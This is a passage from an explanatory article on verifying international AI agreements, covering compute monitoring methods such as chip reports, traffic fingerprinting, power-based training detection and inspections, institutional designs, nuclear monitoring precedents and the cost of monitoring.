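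A third method is to record traffic at the data centre's edge. A device on every cable in and out computes a hash of everything that passes. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier can later demand any part of it and check that it matches the hash. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would reveal misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. The number of checks needed doesn't rise with the data centre's traffic.

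Training leaves a physical trace that power meters can pick up. The chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts and needs only two power readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

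A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. The verifier would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone. Other work with the same rhythm would also trigger the detector, and it cannot identify what a model is learning.

Inspectors need the least technology. They can visit a site, count the chips, interview staff and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), countries would have to switch off any chips whose use the verifiers could not check well enough, and inspectors could confirm that the chips stayed off.

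### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it could show | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports signed by the chip | Location, and perhaps the code that ran | Related security features are on sale, but may not withstand a well-resourced state |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work was described truthfully | Research stage; needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Traffic fingerprints | What entered and left the data centre | A published design |
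| Power measurement | Whether chips are probably training | Suitable meters exist; Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector only on simulated data |
| Inspection | Number and location of chips, and whether they are on | Usable now, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly any kind of violation | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. It lists power monitoring and physical inspection among those that governments could use today, and classes built-in meters and proofs of training as still in research. But a government can have a working power meter without knowing how far to trust its readings when a determined state is trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches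 it studied needed years of research, though inspectors with enough access could often do the same job.

So if two governments wanted an agreement next year, they would have to rely mainly on people to verify it. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work. Some of the proposals share authors, so their consensus is slightly weaker evidence than it looks.

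Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once and describe six: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. As with using several evaluators to test one model, combining methods helps only if they don't share a weakness, which is a good reason to have different organisations build them.

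### Chip makers, data-centre operators and state certifiers

Chip makers know their products best and could build keys and logs into every new chip. But they have customers to protect, and chips that monitor their owners are harder to sell abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches and never should. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory to prevent smuggling. This would leave American firms no choice, but it would probably make Chinese buyers more suspicious.

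Data-centre operators have to host the equipment because they control the cables, the power supply and the building. They are also being inspected, and some, such as Google, train advanced models themselves. An operator can reasonably provide space, electricity and help with repairs, but it should not be able to open a device unobserved or hold the only copy of its readings. Somebody also has to compensate the operator if a faulty device interrupts its customers' work, or it will have good reason to resist installation.

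A national certifier could test the devices and approve laboratories to examine them, using the accreditation standards that already exist for other equipment. That might be enough for an American regulator dealing with an American company, but not between the United States and China, because each government would suspect a back door in anything the other's agency had approved.

An international body is the obvious alternative. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a technical body with staff from some of the countries in the agreement, but treats its design as mainly a political question. A third country could also develop the equipment. In the blog post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that Britain should build on the expertise in its AI Security Institute. Britain has suitable people, but China is unlikely to accept such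 a close American ally as a neutral certifier. It would be more likely to accept British-designed equipment that everyone could take apart.

### Equipment that both sides trust

The host of a monitoring device fears that it will leak secrets, and the verifier fears that the host has altered it to give false readings. Whoever last handled the device in private could have changed it.

Both sides can inspect the plans, watch the manufacture and seal the finished device. They can also choose devices at random. If the host supplies ten identical devices, the verifier can pick one for use and take the other nine away to dismantle. A host that had tampered with one would have a 10% chance of that device being installed and a 90% chance of giving the verifier evidence of the tampering. The host would refuse to let the used device leave, since it might contain secrets, but it could safely give up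 the nine unused ones.

Taking a device apart to check it works well for something simple, but less well for a modern processor, which has billions of tiny components. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check processors, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. No one can repair a flaw in the physical chip after manufacture, either. A processor that both Washington and Beijing trust may therefore be harder to produce than the rest of the verification system.

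Their own design avoids the problem for the device at the data centre's edge. It works roughly like this:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message that could carry hidden information, using random numbers to which both sides have contributed.
2. The gateway computes a hash of the contents and sends it towards the verifier.
3. On the way, a passive optical splitter divides the light signal in two. This is a piece of glass with no software in it.
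4. The operator receives one copy and checks that it contains the correct hash and nothing else. The verifier receives the other.
5. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

Each side can rely on equipment it trusts and on the physics of the splitter, so neither has to trust the other's processor. An American company and a Chinese one could therefore each supply part of the device without a neutral manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

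Some trust is still needed. The secure facility at the end has to process the operator's data without showing them to the verifier, and the paper leaves that facility to others. Inspectors also have to make sure that every cable passes through the gateway. Still, two countries would find it much easier to agree on one small facility for checking samples than on a trusted processor in every data centre.

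### The AI Verification Consortium

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, report that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. The organisation that runs nuclear test-ban monitoring has a staff several times as large, even though the main methods of that technology are decades old. Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI and industry would lead jointly. Philanthropists would supply some of the money, and AI and cloud companies would contribute hardware.

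The consortium would first decide what it wants to verify and by when. It would then give grants and build shared test clusters where teams could develop verification devices and try to break them. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. Few university laboratories can afford this equipment, so shared clusters are a good use of public or charitable money.

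Prizes would reward results on well-defined problems. Fist and colleagues cite the ZPrize competitions, which distributed over $4 million for making a kind of cryptography faster and produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times. In a larger contest, teams would receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could win prizes for detecting violations or for violating an agreement undetected. The consortium would later build a pilot data centre to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

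Buying all this equipment would be a risk, because no existing agreement requires it. In response, the Institute for Progress cites Project Vela, which the US defence research agency ARPA ran to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It paid for satellites and about 120 standard earthquake stations in some 60 countries, and scientists everywhere could use the stations' records. The stations were useful for studying earthquakes whether or not a treaty followed. AI verification would also be useful without an agreement, since a developer could prove to an outside evaluator that customers receive the same model the evaluator tested.

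### Capture, secrecy and misuse

Industry's role in AIVEC creates a risk of capture. Companies whose data centres might one day be inspected would help decide what the inspectors look for, and would lend the hardware on which everyone tests the methods. They could steer the work towards limits that would burden them little. Leaving them out would be worse, because engineers need to try the equipment on realistic clusters. But a separate body should decide when a device is good enough, and the consortium should have to publish the tests that its devices fail. With barely 50 people in the field, that body would struggle to find staff who hadn't worked on the devices. Early grants should therefore also train people whose only job is to attack other teams' designs.

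Secrecy limits what anyone can inspect. A data centre may hold model files worth billions of dollars, and every added device gives thieves another possible way in. Fist and colleagues accept that security trades off against verifiability, and propose separate clusters for the two purposes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states may refuse to include chips at military sites. Leaving those sites out would weaken an agreement, and each side would want to know how many chips the other kept there.

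Verification equipment can also serve other purposes. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the equipment of United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government could similarly use data-centre monitors to steal trade secrets or watch its own critics. Baker and colleagues are especially wary of devices that can be used to punish as well as report, for instance by disabling chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Keeping reporting and punishment in separate devices would be safer still.

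American leadership may put other countries off. Fist and colleagues concede this, but think speed matters more than international support at this stage. That is reasonable for prototypes but would be a mistake for the final equipment, because China has little reason to accept a design it had no part in. Their contest is already meant to be open to national AI institutes, so inviting Chinese engineers to attack the devices early would be a small change.

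### Test-ban monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would outlaw all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring system anyway. The full system will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, and more than 300 are complete. Some detect vibrations in the ground, sea or air, and others sample the air for radioactive material.

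Host countries own and operate the stations. The Vienna organisation sets the technical requirements, certifies each station that meets them, and pays most of the costs, though the host pays for most of the daily operation of auxiliary earthquake stations. The stations digitally sign their data so the organisation can tell if anyone has altered it. Every member country can see the data and decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

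This arrangement has worked well. The system detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea hosts no stations. Its weakness became clear in August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation. Within days, at least four of Russia's air-sampling stations stopped sending data. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary, and two of the stations soon resumed.

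The world could tolerate the gap because stations in other countries can detect the same explosion or radioactive cloud. AI training produces no such signal abroad, so if a data centre's power meter stops reporting, no foreign meter can replace it. An AI agreement would therefore have to treat missing data as a possible violation and give inspectors a right to visit at once. Countries might never use that right. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but that no country has ever done so.

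### Nuclear safeguards equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closer precedent because it works inside the sites it monitors. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. They compare a site's accounts with the material present, then use seals and cameras to detect changes while they are away. The draft treaty on superintelligence mentions more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes applying the same combination of inspections, remote monitoring and material accounting to chips.

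The agency usually owns its seals and cameras. Private companies manufacture them, and member states fund much of the development. The agency tests the equipment for weaknesses and approves it before inspectors use it. The site operator provides space and power, but shouldn't be able to open the equipment without leaving evidence. The agency shares some cameras with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and each must be able to confirm that the recordings are genuine.

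| Job | Test-ban monitoring | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Owning and running the equipment | Host countries | Mostly the IAEA |
| Approving it | The Vienna organisation | The IAEA |
| Seeing the data | All member countries | The IAEA, in confidence |
| Judging a violation | Each country for itself | The IAEA's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |
| What the host can do | Stop sending data | Refuse entry or remove equipment |

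Even if an inspector owns its monitoring equipment, the host can withdraw consent and remove it. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. After saboteurs attacked an Iranian centrifuge workshop in 2021, Iranian officials suggested that the agency's cameras might have helped the attackers, a suggestion the agency's director called absurd. An AI company would have the same worry about a camera above its servers.

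A combination of the two systems would suit AI. An international body should own and test the sensors, as the IAEA does, because a host could disable or alter a device that nobody outside can duplicate. The data should stay confidential, since they could reveal a company's methods. But every country in the agreement should be able to examine the equipment's design and confirm that the readings are genuine, which is closer to test-ban practice.

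The safeguards precedent is weakest for the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and these states don't have to put their military sites under safeguards. Because the United States and China lead in AI, an agreement that exempted them would be close to worthless.

### What monitoring costs, and how much time there is

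Even a reliable system may cost more than countries will pay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. The leader could restart its own work if it found out in time. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months.

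When the leader has less time to respond, it needs faster and more expensive monitoring. In the model, the chance of catching a violation within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings a month. Cheating is unprofitable only if m × w is at least 0.383, which gives a 32% chance of detection. The countries gain enough from cooperation to pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. They therefore need at least 6.9 months to have that chance of catching a cheat, and after month 18.9 of the pause they have less time than that.

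| Change to the example | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do agreed safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a reliable figure for planning. The more useful finding is that cheaper monitoring could make an agreement last longer, which is a good argument for paying for the research before negotiations begin.

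The model also shows that deterring a violation takes less monitoring than preventing one. With just enough monitoring to deter a rational government, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% on the first day would require 0.25 findings a month, about four and a half times what the countries would pay for. If the violation could lead to a catastrophe, the cheapest monitoring that deters would be a poor choice, and governments should decide whether they are paying for deterrence or prevention.

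Research can also make verification harder. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors would have many more sites to consider. Barnett classes a failure of chip monitoring as reversible because engineers can replace a bad device. But chips that have spread widely are hard to find again, and dangerous models are almost impossible to recall.

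Better equipment might not produce an agreement. The forum post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no consensus on how much proven, ready-to-use verification would change political leaders' decisions. Governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and better equipment doesn't change that. But if they changed their minds before the equipment was ready, they would have few options except switching off the chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also stop every useful service running on those chips.
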